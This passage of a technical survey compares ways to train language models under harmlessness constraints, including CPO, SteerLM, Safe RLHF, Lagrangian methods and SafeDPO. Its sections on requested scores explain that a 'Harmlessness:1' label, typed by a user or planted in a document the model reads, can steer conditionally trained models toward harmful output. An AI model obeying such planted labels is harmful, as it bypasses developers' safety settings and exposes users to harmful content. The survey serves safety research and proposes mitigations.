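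Moving the reference point up to the floor, at (0, 0.95), only partly solves this. The first model's hypervolume drops to zero, as it should. But the second model's drops to 0.01, all of it from the setting at (0.5, 0.97). Its more helpful setting, at (0.6, 0.95), is also acceptable but adds nothing to the hypervolume because it lies exactly on the floor. A more useful comparison would report the share of available settings that meet the floor and the best helpfulness among them. None of the first model's settings meet the floor, while both of the second model's do, with a best helpfulness of 0.6.

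## Controllable preference optimization and requested scores

A developer who needs a minimum level of harmlessness could request that level directly instead of searching for a weight that produces it. Several methods train a model to follow such requests, which the user or developer writes into the prompt as scores. A requested score specifies a level, as a constraint does and a weight does not. But training treats that level as a target, and can still favor a response that misses it if the response does better on something else. A model that learns to follow requests for high harmlessness usually also learns to follow requests for low harmlessness.

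### The two stages of CPO

In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) put short labels such as "Harmlessness:5" before the prompt. Their method, CPO, trains a model in two stages.

The first stage is supervised. Each example consists of a prompt x, a response y and the ratings c₁, c₂, … that the response received, and the model learns to predict the response from the other two:

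maximize E[ log π(y | c₁, c₂, …, x) ]

Some examples carry a label for one objective and others for two or three, so the model also learns to handle partial requests.

A model that fitted this data perfectly would answer a request c with the responses that carry that label, in proportion to how common they are:

π(y | c, x) = data(y | x) · P(c | x, y) / P(c | x)

Here data(y | x) is the share of response y in the training data, and P(c | x, y) is the chance that it carries the label c. If labels had no errors, requesting harmless responses would reduce the probability of harmful ones to zero, which no finite weight under a KL penalty can do. But labels contain errors. Suppose 30% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, and 5% of the harmful ones are mislabelled as harmless. The request then produces a harmful answer 2.1% of the time. If 90% of the responses are harmful, as they might be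 for a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training), the same error rate leads to a harmful answer 31% of the time.

The second stage is a conditional form of DPO. Guo and colleagues attach a request to each prompt, score four existing responses against it, and form pairs of better and worse responses. The model then trains on these pairs with the request still in the prompt. Changing the request can reverse the ranking of two responses, so training may encourage a response under one request and discourage it under another.

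### A target, not a minimum

The score that decides which response is better is a weighted sum:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

where gᵢ = −kᵢ · |pᵢ − cᵢ| if the request covers objective i, and gᵢ = pᵢ if it does not

The response's rating on objective i is pᵢ, the requested rating is cᵢ, and kᵢ sets the penalty for each point of difference between them. The table shows scores for three constructed answers, with weights of 0.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness and k = 1.

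| Answer (helpfulness, harmlessness) | No request | Harmlessness:5 | Harmlessness:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 3) | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B (2, 5) | 3.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| C (5, 1) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

When the request is Harmlessness:5, answer B meets it exactly and scores 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1.0. Answer A misses it by two points but scores 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so A is the preferred answer in training.

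With k = 1, asking for the maximum harmlessness score of 5 ranks answers exactly as an ordinary weighted sum does. No answer can exceed 5, so the distance is always 5 − p, and every answer's score drops by the same 2.5 points. Guo and colleagues set k to 0.5, which halves the influence of harmlessness whenever someone requests it. A's lead over B would then grow from 0.5 to 1.0.

A request for the lowest rating gives harmlessness a negative weight, because each additional point of safety moves the answer further from the target. Under Harmlessness:1, the most harmful answer, C, ranks first. Shi and colleagues reversed safety training by giving a harmlessness model a negative weight when they combined outputs, and CPO builds a similar reversal into training. A request in the middle of the scale penalizes overshooting as much as falling short, so under Harmlessness:3, ratings of 2 and 4 receive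 the same penalty.

The developer can make the safest answer win regardless of helpfulness by giving harmlessness enough weight. On a scale of 1 to 5 with k = 1, any weight above 0.8 is enough, because one point of harmlessness then outweighs the largest possible difference in helpfulness. When the requested score is Harmlessness:1, the same weight would make the most harmful answer win regardless of helpfulness.

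These trade-offs were probably rare in the training data. UltraFeedback, the source of the helpfulness and honesty ratings, contains no safety data. For harmlessness, Guo and colleagues built UltraSafety, which pairs 3,000 harmful instructions with jailbreak prompts and includes four responses to each. GPT-4 rated those responses only as harmful (0) or harmless (1). The labels Harmlessness:1 and Harmlessness:5 correspond to these two ratings, so the model learned no intermediate levels of harmlessness.

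### Results on Mistral-7B

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and tested its helpfulness on MT-Bench, its honesty on HaluEval 2.0, and its harmlessness on 200 adversarial prompts from the HackaPrompt competition. GPT-4 graded the responses on a scale the paper describes as 1 to 10.

| Model and request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
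| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO (one objective per round) | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, Helpfulness:5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, Honesty:5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, Harmlessness:5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| CPO, reported overall | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The labels have a large effect. Changing the request from Harmlessness:5 to Helpfulness:5 lowers harmlessness from 7.30 to 3.37, well below ordinary DPO's score. The opposite change lowers helpfulness from 7.11 to 4.09.

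The overall result of 7.69 combines column scores from different requests, so no single setting achieved it. The best single setting averaged 6.71, the same as Curry-DPO, which needs no label. Llama-2-7B-chat, an existing model with different training data, averaged 6.92. Guo and colleagues test a request for 5 on all three objectives, but they illustrate it with only one prompt, about hiding money from law enforcement. With only helpfulness and honesty set to 5, the model listed offshore accounts and shell companies. Adding Harmlessness:5 made it warn against breaking the law and suggest legal ways to manage wealth. One example isn't enough to determine how often the combination works or how much it reduces helpfulness.

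A harmlessness score of 7.30 appears to mean that about 73% of responses were harmless. The scores are almost certainly not averages on the stated scale of 1 to 10, because the grading template allows only 0 or 1, and one CPO result for the hardest group of prompts is 0.27. The scores also match percentages calculated from 69, 57 and 74 prompts in the three difficulty groups, which add up to 200.

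On that reading, about 27% of responses were harmful under Harmlessness:5, 49% under ordinary DPO and 66% under Helpfulness:5. Even with the safest request, 45% of responses in the hardest group were harmful. Attacks are much harsher than everyday use, but none of the tested requests would meet a 5% limit on harmful responses to prompts like these. The test measures harmful content, not how often an attack takes control of the model, because the template counts "I have been PWNED", the phrase that HackaPrompt's attackers tried to elicit, as harmless.

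Helpfulness:5 is more likely to be so unsafe because of the prompts that came with each label than because of the scoring rule. If helpfulness labels mostly came with ordinary questions and harmlessness labels with dangerous ones, the model could have learned to answer under the first label and refuse under the second. That would also fit the sharp fall in helpfulness under Harmlessness:5, although the paper doesn't test this explanation. The scoring rule doesn't explain the result, because when the request covers only helpfulness, the score still includes the full harmlessness rating, and k = 0.5 reduces the influence of helpfulness.

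### What training on low scores adds

A separate experiment on one objective at a time shows how each stage affects harmlessness:

| Training | Harmlessness:1 | Harmlessness:5 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 5.10 | 6.30 |
| First stage, then ordinary DPO | 7.50 | 7.20 |
| Both stages of CPO | 1.56 | 7.64 |

After the first stage, the label makes only a modest difference. Ordinary DPO then raises harmlessness under both labels and removes that difference. Guo and colleagues count this loss of control as a drawback. It would be one for a quality such as level of detail, but it is an advantage for an objective that must never be given up, because the model is similarly safe whichever label the user writes.

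CPO's second stage restores control mainly by making the low setting worse. At the high setting, it scores 0.44 higher than ordinary DPO, or about four percentage points, which is within sampling error for 200 prompts. At the low setting, it scores 5.94 lower than ordinary DPO, and about 84% of its responses are harmful. Supervised training without any labels scored 2.60 in the same experiment, so the model given the low label was less safe than one with no preference training.

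The experiment covers only the two ends of the scale and a single base model. It also considers harmlessness alone, so it doesn't show whether a model trained with ordinary DPO on all the objectives together would stay as safe without losing helpfulness. But it gives developers little reason to train on requests for low harmlessness, which nobody should make.

### The case for control

Guo and colleagues argue that a model need not maximize every objective at once. People may care most about usefulness when they have a problem to solve and most about moral considerations when a question is controversial. Fixing some objectives at requested levels leaves fewer to maximize, which reduces the conflict between objectives. Their results support part of this argument, since CPO with the matching label beat DPO on all three benchmarks.

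The controllable preference optimization paper also acknowledges that a single label cannot balance the objectives across different scenarios, and gives Helpfulness:5 on a harmful prompt as an example. The label has to change with the prompt, so the reported overall score is better understood as the result of choosing the right label every time.

A classifier could make that choice automatically. If it assigned Harmlessness:5 to every attack and Helpfulness:5 to every ordinary question, the model would score 7.30 on harmlessness and 7.11 on helpfulness. The model would answer any attack the classifier missed under the less safe setting. If the missed attacks were typical, the share of harmless responses would start at about 73% and fall by 0.39 percentage points for every 1% of attacks missed. The classifier could miss 55% of attacks before the model became as unsafe as DPO, and the model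 would still be more helpful than DPO on ordinary questions.

That is an advantage over one fixed compromise. However, the attacks that fool a classifier are unlikely to be typical, and even perfect choices would leave about 27% of responses to these attacks harmful. A classifier that reliably recognized the attacks could also block them without a steerable model.

In an experiment on helpfulness and honesty, increasing k strengthened control throughout but improved performance only up to a point. Guo and colleagues judged k = 0.4 a good balance. They didn't repeat this test for harmlessness, so it is unclear whether a harsher penalty for missing a high requested harmlessness score would make the model safer or just less useful.

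### Requesting rewards, attributes or directions

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts numerical reward scores in the prompt and uses only supervised training. After a first round of training on existing responses, the model generates new ones for requested scores near the Pareto front. A filter removes a new response only if it falls at or below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every reward, and the rest are added to the training data. A response in the top 30% for helpfulness is therefore kept, however low its harmlessness score is.

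Users of Rewards-in-Context choose preference weights, which a formula converts into requested scores. With N objectives, a weight of at least 1/N becomes a request for the highest score in the training data. A smaller weight w becomes a request for:

r_min + N · w · (r_max − r_min)

With two objectives, any harmlessness weight from 0.5 to 1 sets the requested harmlessness score to its maximum, a weight of 0.25 sets it to the midpoint, and a weight of 0 sets it to the minimum, which corresponds to the least harmless kind of response in the data. In a weighted sum, a weight of 0 would only remove harmlessness from the total.

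Gu and colleagues criticize the formula because all weights above 1/N on an objective produce the same requested score, which limits the range of trade-offs. For harmlessness, this repetition is the formula's most attractive feature, since half of the settings produce a request for the maximum score. The model may still fail to reach the requested score. Gu and colleagues also point out that most responses in Anthropic's data have middling scores, so the model is trained on few examples that score very high on both objectives.

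Yang and colleagues tested the requested-scores method on Llama-2-7B with 2,000 prompts. It produced a better Pareto front than soups or separate runs on weighted rewards, and training took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for five weighted runs. He and colleagues later compared this method with their own. Neither test shows how many responses were harmful for each set of requested scores.

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses ratings from 0 to 9 for seven attributes, including quality, humor, toxicity and violence. A separate model learns to predict the ratings and labels the training responses, and the language model learns to write responses that match the labels. The language model then generates responses to requests for top quality, the predictor rates them, and another round of training uses those ratings instead of the requested ones. This corrects some mismatches between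 request and result, but *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method does not explicitly make responses match the requested attributes. SteerLM 2.0 adds a KL loss that pulls the model toward the distribution implied by the attribute predictor, much like the ideal formula for CPO's first stage. The match is still approximate and limited by the predictor's accuracy.

A user can also request scores that no response could achieve together. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of asking for a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in very few words, and warn that SteerLM may respond unpredictably to such a request. Writing a high safety score into the prompt is therefore not evidence that the model can reach it.

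Wang and colleagues' alternative, directional preference alignment, replaces the requested scores with a direction, which is a list of numbers whose squares sum to one. The user might enter 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, and the model should maximize 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity. To train the model, they sample several directions for each prompt, generate 16 responses per direction, and fine-tune on the one with the highest weighted score. A direction can't be unattainable, because the model only has to find the best available trade-off. But users lose the ability to specify a score level, which made requested scores resemble a constraint.

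Directions can also have negative components. This is useful for discouraging long answers, but a negative component for harmlessness would reward harm. Wang and colleagues trained only on directions from pure helpfulness to an equal balance of helpfulness and brevity. They tested Mistral-7B on these two qualities, not on harmlessness. Their model outperformed SteerLM and DPO on the reward model's scores, but it was only competitive with DPO when GPT-4 judged the answers. They warn that the trained model could produce harmful content if the reward model fails to recognize it.

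More recent work continues both approaches. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) mixes separate preference directions and again measures control over helpfulness and verbosity. *Steerable by Design* (2026) moves conditioning into pretraining and uses SteerLM-style fine-tuning as a baseline, with 361,018 conversations labeled with the requested concepts. Neither approach makes a requested score a binding constraint on the model's output.

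### Who sets the request

Dong and colleagues designed SteerLM so that end users could change the attributes, and they mention realistic game characters as a reason to allow toxic responses. They sensibly left hate speech and personal information out of the labels because these should always be off. But they trained on all 48,800 conversations in the Open Assistant dataset, unfiltered, so omitting the label removed a way to request hate speech but left the examples in the training data. A request for high toxicity might still produce hate speech.

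The developer, rather than the user, can set the requested scores. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) did this for a later SteerLM model. Except when demonstrating steerability, they set toxicity, humor and creativity to 0 and the other attributes to 4, the top of that model's scale. Users of a service with such fixed values would see an ordinary model, but the harmful settings would still exist in the network, and the developer would have to keep users from reaching them.

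This is harder than hiding a slider, because the request is text in the prompt. A user who knows the format could type "Harmlessness:1" into a message, and a document the model reads could contain the same text. Developers can remove such labels from outside text before adding their own, or limit which values they accept. It would be better to send the request through a channel that users cannot write to. Guo and colleagues warn that adversarial users may steer the model toward harmful content, and leave it to developers to decide whether to give full access. Yang and colleagues say that every conditional training method faces this problem, and recommend additional checks and filters.

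None of these measures works once people can run the model themselves. Dong and colleagues published a 13-billion-parameter SteerLM model for download, and anyone with a copy can set the requested toxicity score to 9.

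## Training to a threshold instead of a weight

A developer who needs one model for one fixed use can train it to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score at or below a threshold d. The developer chooses how much harm to permit, and training finds the corresponding weight between helpfulness and harm, whereas a developer who sets the weight directly finds out how much harm results only afterwards. A threshold suits a safety requirement better, but it limits only the average harm on a particular mix of prompts, as scored by a learned cost model.

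### How the multiplier adapts

The exchange rate is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and most methods find it by repeating three steps:

1. Update the language model to increase helpfulness − λ · cost, with the usual KL penalty.
2. Generate responses to a batch of prompts and average their costs.
3. Move λ in proportion to the violation, without letting it fall below zero:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (average cost − d) )

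Here η is a step size. When average cost is above d, λ rises and training penalizes harm more heavily; when average cost is below d, λ falls and training gives helpfulness more relative weight.

A 1% limit requires a λ of about 0.86 when β is 0.1 on the constructed prompt with a refusal, a partial answer and a harmful answer. The table starts from λ = 0 with a step size of 0.5, and assumes the model reaches its exact optimum before each change in λ.

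| Updates so far | λ | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 29.7% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 2.4% |

Each change in λ is proportional to the violation, so progress is slowest near the limit. A developer who stopped after ten updates would have a model that gives harmful responses at more than twice the permitted rate. With a step size of 1, λ overshoots to 0.97, where only 0.3% of responses are harmful, and then slowly falls.

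Adapting λ helps when the prompts change. In the earlier example, with λ fixed at 0.86, adding one unusual prompt doubled the average harm. Continued updates would raise λ until the average returned to the limit.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to a language model. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the questions raised agreement among the workers to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, from 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

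The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safety labels. To use the labels, Dai and colleagues imagine a response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of zero. The chance that a response is unsafe is then the chance that it "beats" this imaginary one on harm:

P(unsafe) = σ( C(x, y) )

A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the response is unsafe, a cost of 0 to 50%, and a cost of −2 to 12%. Without this zero point, the violation used to update λ would be undefined.

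The team put Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, through three rounds of training. In each round they collected new responses and labels, fitted new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training again. From the second round on, they also attacked the model and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. The share of evaluation prompts that drew harmful answers, as labeled by crowdworkers, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

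These gains come from three rounds of new data as well as from the constraint, so a comparison with fixed penalties isolates the constraint's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained models on helpfulness − ν · cost for seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100. Extreme values improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF.

This result is a little surprising. Under a KL penalty, the constrained optimum is also the optimum for one particular fixed λ, so if training always reached its optimum, the best fixed λ would do as well as an adaptive one. Perhaps that value lay between the ones tested, or perhaps the adaptive run did better because λ could be high while the model was unsafe and lower afterwards. Either way, adapting λ had a practical advantage, because the developer did not have to guess its value.

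Dai and colleagues set a limit on average cost, which does not fix the violation rate, so their final 2.45% is a measured result rather than a limit they set. Li and colleagues ran the same method and got a much worse result. The original experiments covered only single exchanges. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model.

### Calculating the multiplier before training

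Each change in λ gives the language model a new objective, which makes training expensive and sometimes unstable. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Xinmeng Huang and colleagues find λ first and train only once. They can do this because the KL-penalized optimum has an exact form for every λ. Its average cost on a prompt follows from responses that the reference model has already produced, with each response i weighted by its helpfulness rᵢ and cost cᵢ:

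average cost at λ ≈ Σ cᵢ · exp( (rᵢ − λcᵢ)/β ) / Σ exp( (rᵢ − λcᵢ)/β )

The developer averages this over prompts and looks for the λ that meets the limit. Huang and colleagues used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then trained the model with a form of DPO on synthetic preferences that follow the combined reward. To try a different limit, a developer can reuse the same responses and repeat only the calculation, which takes little compute, and the single training run.

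The method requires the trained model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by at least a margin b. Any constant that the safety model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels in the difference, so the method also works with comparisons alone. A second version uses DPO-trained models in place of the reward and safety models. But if the reference model is very unsafe, the trained model can be much safer and still not be acceptable.

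The calculation predicted the measured safety gains well for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4 on Alpaca-7B, and the trained models nearly met their constraints. Because they fell slightly short, a developer with a strict limit should aim for a somewhat larger margin than required. The agreement between predictions and measurements is good evidence that training came close to the calculated optimum, but both used the same cost model, so it isn't good evidence that people would judge the responses equally safe.

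The calculation also depends on which responses the reference model produces. If it gives a certain harmful response once in a thousand tries, about 88% of sets of 128 responses will not contain it. With β = 0.1 and a reward one point above the alternatives, training without a penalty would multiply that response's odds by about 22,000. A λ calculated from one of those sets could therefore be far too low.

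*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does the same calculation when the model writes its answer. The method, LARA, leaves the network unchanged and scores possible outputs by r − λc. Average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search on a small set of prompts quickly finds the right value. The search covers only values up to a chosen maximum, so if the limit requires a larger λ, the search returns the maximum and the limit is not met.

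One way to use the score is best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The LARA paper links the calibrated λ directly to the constrained optimum for methods that sample whole responses, and calls it a heuristic for methods that steer token by token. Even best-of-N only approximates that optimum, though. On the constructed prompt, a λ of 0.86 scores the refusal 0, the harmful answer 0.14 and the partial answer 0.6. Best-of-N therefore returns the harmful answer whenever the N samples include it but no partial answer:

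harmful share = (2/3)^N − (1/3)^N

This is 18.5% for N = 4, 3.9% for N = 8 and 0.2% for N = 16, whereas exact sampling would give 1%. The developer has to test λ and N together.

In the paper's experiments, LARA improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N was the strongest decoding method and came close to models fine-tuned directly on preferences. According to the paper, calibration may be sensitive to a mismatch between the calibration prompts and those the model later receives.

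### Hard and soft objectives

Preference weights and thresholds can work together. Yining Li, Peizhong Ju and Ness Shroff, in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, divide the objectives into soft ones, which users may trade against each other, and hard ones, which must each meet a threshold. For given preference weights w, the model trains on:

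Σ w_k R_k (soft objectives) + Σ λ_j R_j (hard objectives)

Each R_j is a reward with its threshold subtracted, so the constraint requires its average to be at least zero. The weights w sum to one and cover only the soft objectives, so a user can ask for more detail and less humor, but safety has no weight for them to reduce. However, training sets λ_j for one choice of w, and a different choice may need a different λ_j. The next section covers this problem.

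### Why ordinary updates oscillate

Updating the model and λ in turn can make both oscillate. If λ is too low, the model becomes more harmful, so λ rises. By the time harm is back at the right level, λ is too high and continues to push harm down. The model becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the cycle repeats.

Li, Ju and Shroff illustrate this with a problem that has no KL penalty. In its simplest form, let u be the excess harm and v the amount by which λ exceeds its correct value. Each step changes both:

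u ← u − αv
v ← v + αu

The correct solution is u = v = 0, but the path spirals outward from it. Each step multiplies the distance from the solution, √(u² + v²), by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, the distance grows to about 1.64 after 100 steps.

Under suitable conditions, the average over all steps still approaches the solution. This doesn't help a developer who deploys the last model. The developer could reproduce the average by randomly choosing one of the saved models for each response, but some of those models would violate the limit.

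The proposed remedy, an optimistic update, anticipates the next step by extrapolating from the last two. Where the ordinary method moves along the current gradient g_t, the optimistic one moves along:

2g_t − g_{t−1}

In the example above, this shrinks the distance to about 0.61 after 100 steps.

A second example in the paper includes a KL penalty and looks more like RLHF. It has one prompt with two answers, the first earning a reward of 1 and the second 0. The model may give the first answer at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly that often, so the best policy is the reference model itself. Training still has to find λ = 1, the value at which both answers are equally attractive. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates kept oscillating, while the optimistic method settled on the correct policy.

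Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the optimistic method's last model approaches the constrained optimum at a geometric rate if training can adjust every response's probability freely. They assume that some policy meets every hard threshold with some margin, that the rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least p_min > 0.

For real networks, the proof also requires that small parameter changes have only limited effects on log-probabilities and that errors in each update stay small. Training then reaches only a neighborhood of the best model the network can represent. That neighborhood may include models slightly over the limit, and its size depends on p_min, which is tiny for long texts. Even a model that chose uniformly among 32,000 tokens would give a specific 100-token response a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The theorem therefore explains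 why optimistic updates are stable, but it does not give developers a usable bound on harm.

The experiment used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. The step sizes were deliberately large, to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic run met the constraint, while the ordinary run ended with worse safety. The optimistic model also scored better on both objectives in testing. These results show that the optimistic method tolerates poor step sizes, but they don't show that it beats well-tuned ordinary training. Unlike the theory, the implementation updated the language model with PPO and applied the extrapolation only to λ.

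*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends these convergence results by proving global convergence for two constrained algorithms that learn from human feedback without fitting reward models. It treats use of the model as a continuing series of interactions rather than a single response.

Even if training converges to a model that satisfies the constraints, earlier models may violate them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy that produces responses during training to satisfy the harmlessness constraints, including temporary variants used only to collect feedback, and proves that this holds with high probability. This stronger requirement matters most when real users give the feedback. In the worked example above, they would have encountered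 models whose harmful share was 98%, then 30%, then 9%.

### Drawing a Pareto front with thresholds

Thresholds can also select points on a Pareto front that weighted sums cannot. In the earlier example of three models, no weighted sum selected the balanced model B. If the developer requires a safety score of at least 0.6 and then maximizes helpfulness, A is ruled out and B is selected because it is more helpful than C.

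Agnihotri and colleagues build on this idea in multi-objective preference optimization (MOPO), which has one primary objective and sets a lower limit on each of the others. MOPO expresses the primary objective and the limits as probabilities of winning a comparison, so it needs no reward models. A limit of 0.6 on harmlessness means that the model's responses must win, on average, at least 60% of harmlessness comparisons against a comparison policy's responses. As with a margin over the reference model, meeting the limit does not make the responses acceptable if the comparison policy is unsafe.

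MOPO also allows for errors in the data. Agnihotri and colleagues note that the primary objective only needs estimates that rank responses well, whereas a constraint depends on the estimated values. If an estimate is too high, a model can appear to meet its limit but fail to meet it in use. They therefore find the reweighting of the data, within a fixed KL distance ε, that gives the lowest estimate of a constrained objective, and require that estimate to meet the limit. A larger ε gives more protection, but it does not correspond to a stated level of confidence.

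In a synthetic test with a known Pareto front, DPO missed large parts of the front whether the training data reflected one objective, a weighted mixture, or only the comparisons on which both objectives agreed. Solving the constrained problem came close to the front. Agnihotri and colleagues then trained five language models, from Phi-1.5 to Llama-3.1-8B, on assistant and summarization tasks. They report that MOPO consistently dominated the alternatives.

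Training models with different limits traces out a Pareto front. The models trained with the most permissive limits may be unacceptable, but the developer knows which limit each model was meant to satisfy, which is an advantage over using weights.

### Putting the constraint into preference data

Most of these methods limit an average. SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, and BSO, a 2026 generalization of it, start instead from a constraint on every response. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive both from a reward that subtracts a fixed penalty C from any unsafe response:

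safe reward = helpfulness − C · (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe)

As C grows without limit, the optimum approaches that of the strict problem. A very large C makes training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues get most of its effect by editing the preference data:

- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two, so that the safe response counts as preferred.
- If both responses are unsafe, they drop the pair.

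A moderate C remains in the loss. When a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one, the SafeDPO loss is:

−log σ( u − C )

Here u is β times the log of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the safe response over the unsafe one, relative to the reference model. Setting C = 0 gives the ordinary DPO loss. With C = 5, training keeps pushing the two responses apart strongly until u is above 5. BSO allows other loss functions with the same ideal solution, and its default emphasizes these safe-unsafe pairs more.

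The swap has a stronger effect than the moderate C suggests. After it, the safe response wins every comparison against an unsafe one, so the loss keeps falling as u grows and never reaches a minimum. Training forever would drive the unsafe response's probability toward zero, which no finite reward under a KL penalty can do. Real training stops long before that, and the effect on responses outside the dataset depends on how well the network generalizes.

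Dropping pairs is more questionable. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the order of two unsafe responses doesn't matter, because the ideal model gives almost no probability to either. But a prompt whose recorded responses are all unsafe then contributes nothing to training, and the model may most need to improve on these prompts. A developer could add a refusal as the preferred response for each one.

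The team tested BSO on models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, using PKU-SafeRLHF, and reported a consistently better trade-off between safety and helpfulness than other methods. Both approaches are simpler than Safe RLHF because they need no cost model or reinforcement learning. But neither has a threshold d or adjusts C to a measured violation, so the developer learns the violation rate only by testing the finished model.

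Other methods keep the cost model but change what they constrain. Peng and colleagues constrain clipped costs, as described earlier, and the 2026 method RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### A safety test with stated confidence

Chittepu and colleagues keep the limit on average cost but add the safety test described earlier, which returns a model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is low enough. To make passing more likely, they train under a stricter constraint than the one they test:

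average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

Here τ is the threshold. The extra term is needed because training repeatedly checks the model against the same data, so a model can look safe partly by luck. K depends on the batch size, the number of test prompts and the allowed failure probability δ. With 128 responses per batch, 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the formula gives K ≈ 0.5.

This stricter constraint also discourages safety compensation, although that was not its purpose. Costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, with a standard deviation of 7.5. The training constraint adds about 3.75 to the average, and the resulting 1.25 exceeds a limit of zero. A model with these costs would still pass the final test, which adds only about 0.15 to the average with 4,000 prompts.

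Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, and compared the results with those of Safe RLHF. GPT-4o mini judged responses from the two larger models, and results for the smallest were similar.

| Comparison with Safe RLHF | Llama3.2-3B: better / tied / worse | Qwen2.5-3B: better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% / 15% / 30% | 57% / 14% / 29% |
| Harmlessness | 46% / 25% / 29% | 49% / 18% / 33% |
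| Overall, on safety prompts | 28% / 55% / 17% | 35% / 45% / 20% |

The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used 100 prompts each. If the two methods were equally harmless, splits at least as uneven as these would occur by chance about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. The improvement in harmlessness is therefore plausible but not firmly established for either model alone.

They also ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 0.1, and it never returned a model whose average cost was over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. However, every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment shows that the training was cautious enough but not whether the test would catch an unsafe model.

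Llama models trained with Safe RLHF met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. Each result comes from a single run. The printed algorithm compares the confidence bound on raw cost with 0, whatever the threshold τ is. At τ = −4, a model with an average cost of −1 could pass, so an implementation should compare the bound with τ instead.

### What the confidence statement covers

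With δ = 0.1, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost is above the limit. This does not mean that 90% of responses are safe, or even that a model that passes has a 90% chance of meeting the limit.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 candidate models are slightly over the limit and each has a 10% chance of passing, while the other five are safe and always pass. On average, 14.5 models pass, and 9.5 of them are over the limit. The procedure's guarantee holds, since it returned an unsafe model less than 10% of the time, but about two thirds of the models it returned are unsafe.

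Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. A developer who trains a new candidate after each failure and tests it on fresh data risks up to a 10% chance of error each time. After ten attempts with candidates just over the limit, the chance that at least one has passed is about 65%. To keep the overall chance at 10%, the developer has to plan the number of attempts in advance and divide δ among them.

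The test also assumes that the average measured cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts unless rare responses have extreme costs. Chittepu and colleagues describe an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality. It requires only that costs stay within a known range, but it is much harder to pass. With 4,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and costs between −20 and 20, it adds about 0.68 to the average, compared with 0.06 for the normal-based test when the standard deviation is 3.

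### Errors in the cost model and changes in the prompts

More test prompts reduce sampling error, but they cannot correct a cost model that scores a harmful response as safe. In Safe RLHF, the first cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly. After the team added prompts from successful attacks, accuracy was lower, at 84.5% for the second model and 85.9% for the third.

Suppose half of a language model's responses are harmful, and a cost model misclassifies 14% of the harmful responses and 14% of the safe ones. If training removed every response that the cost model flagged and left the others in proportion, 14% of the remaining responses would be harmful, although the measured violation rate would be zero. Only 2.45% of the responses from Dai and colleagues' final model were harmful by human labels. Collecting new labels on the current model's responses in every round probably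 helped, because it exposed cost-model mistakes that training had begun to exploit.

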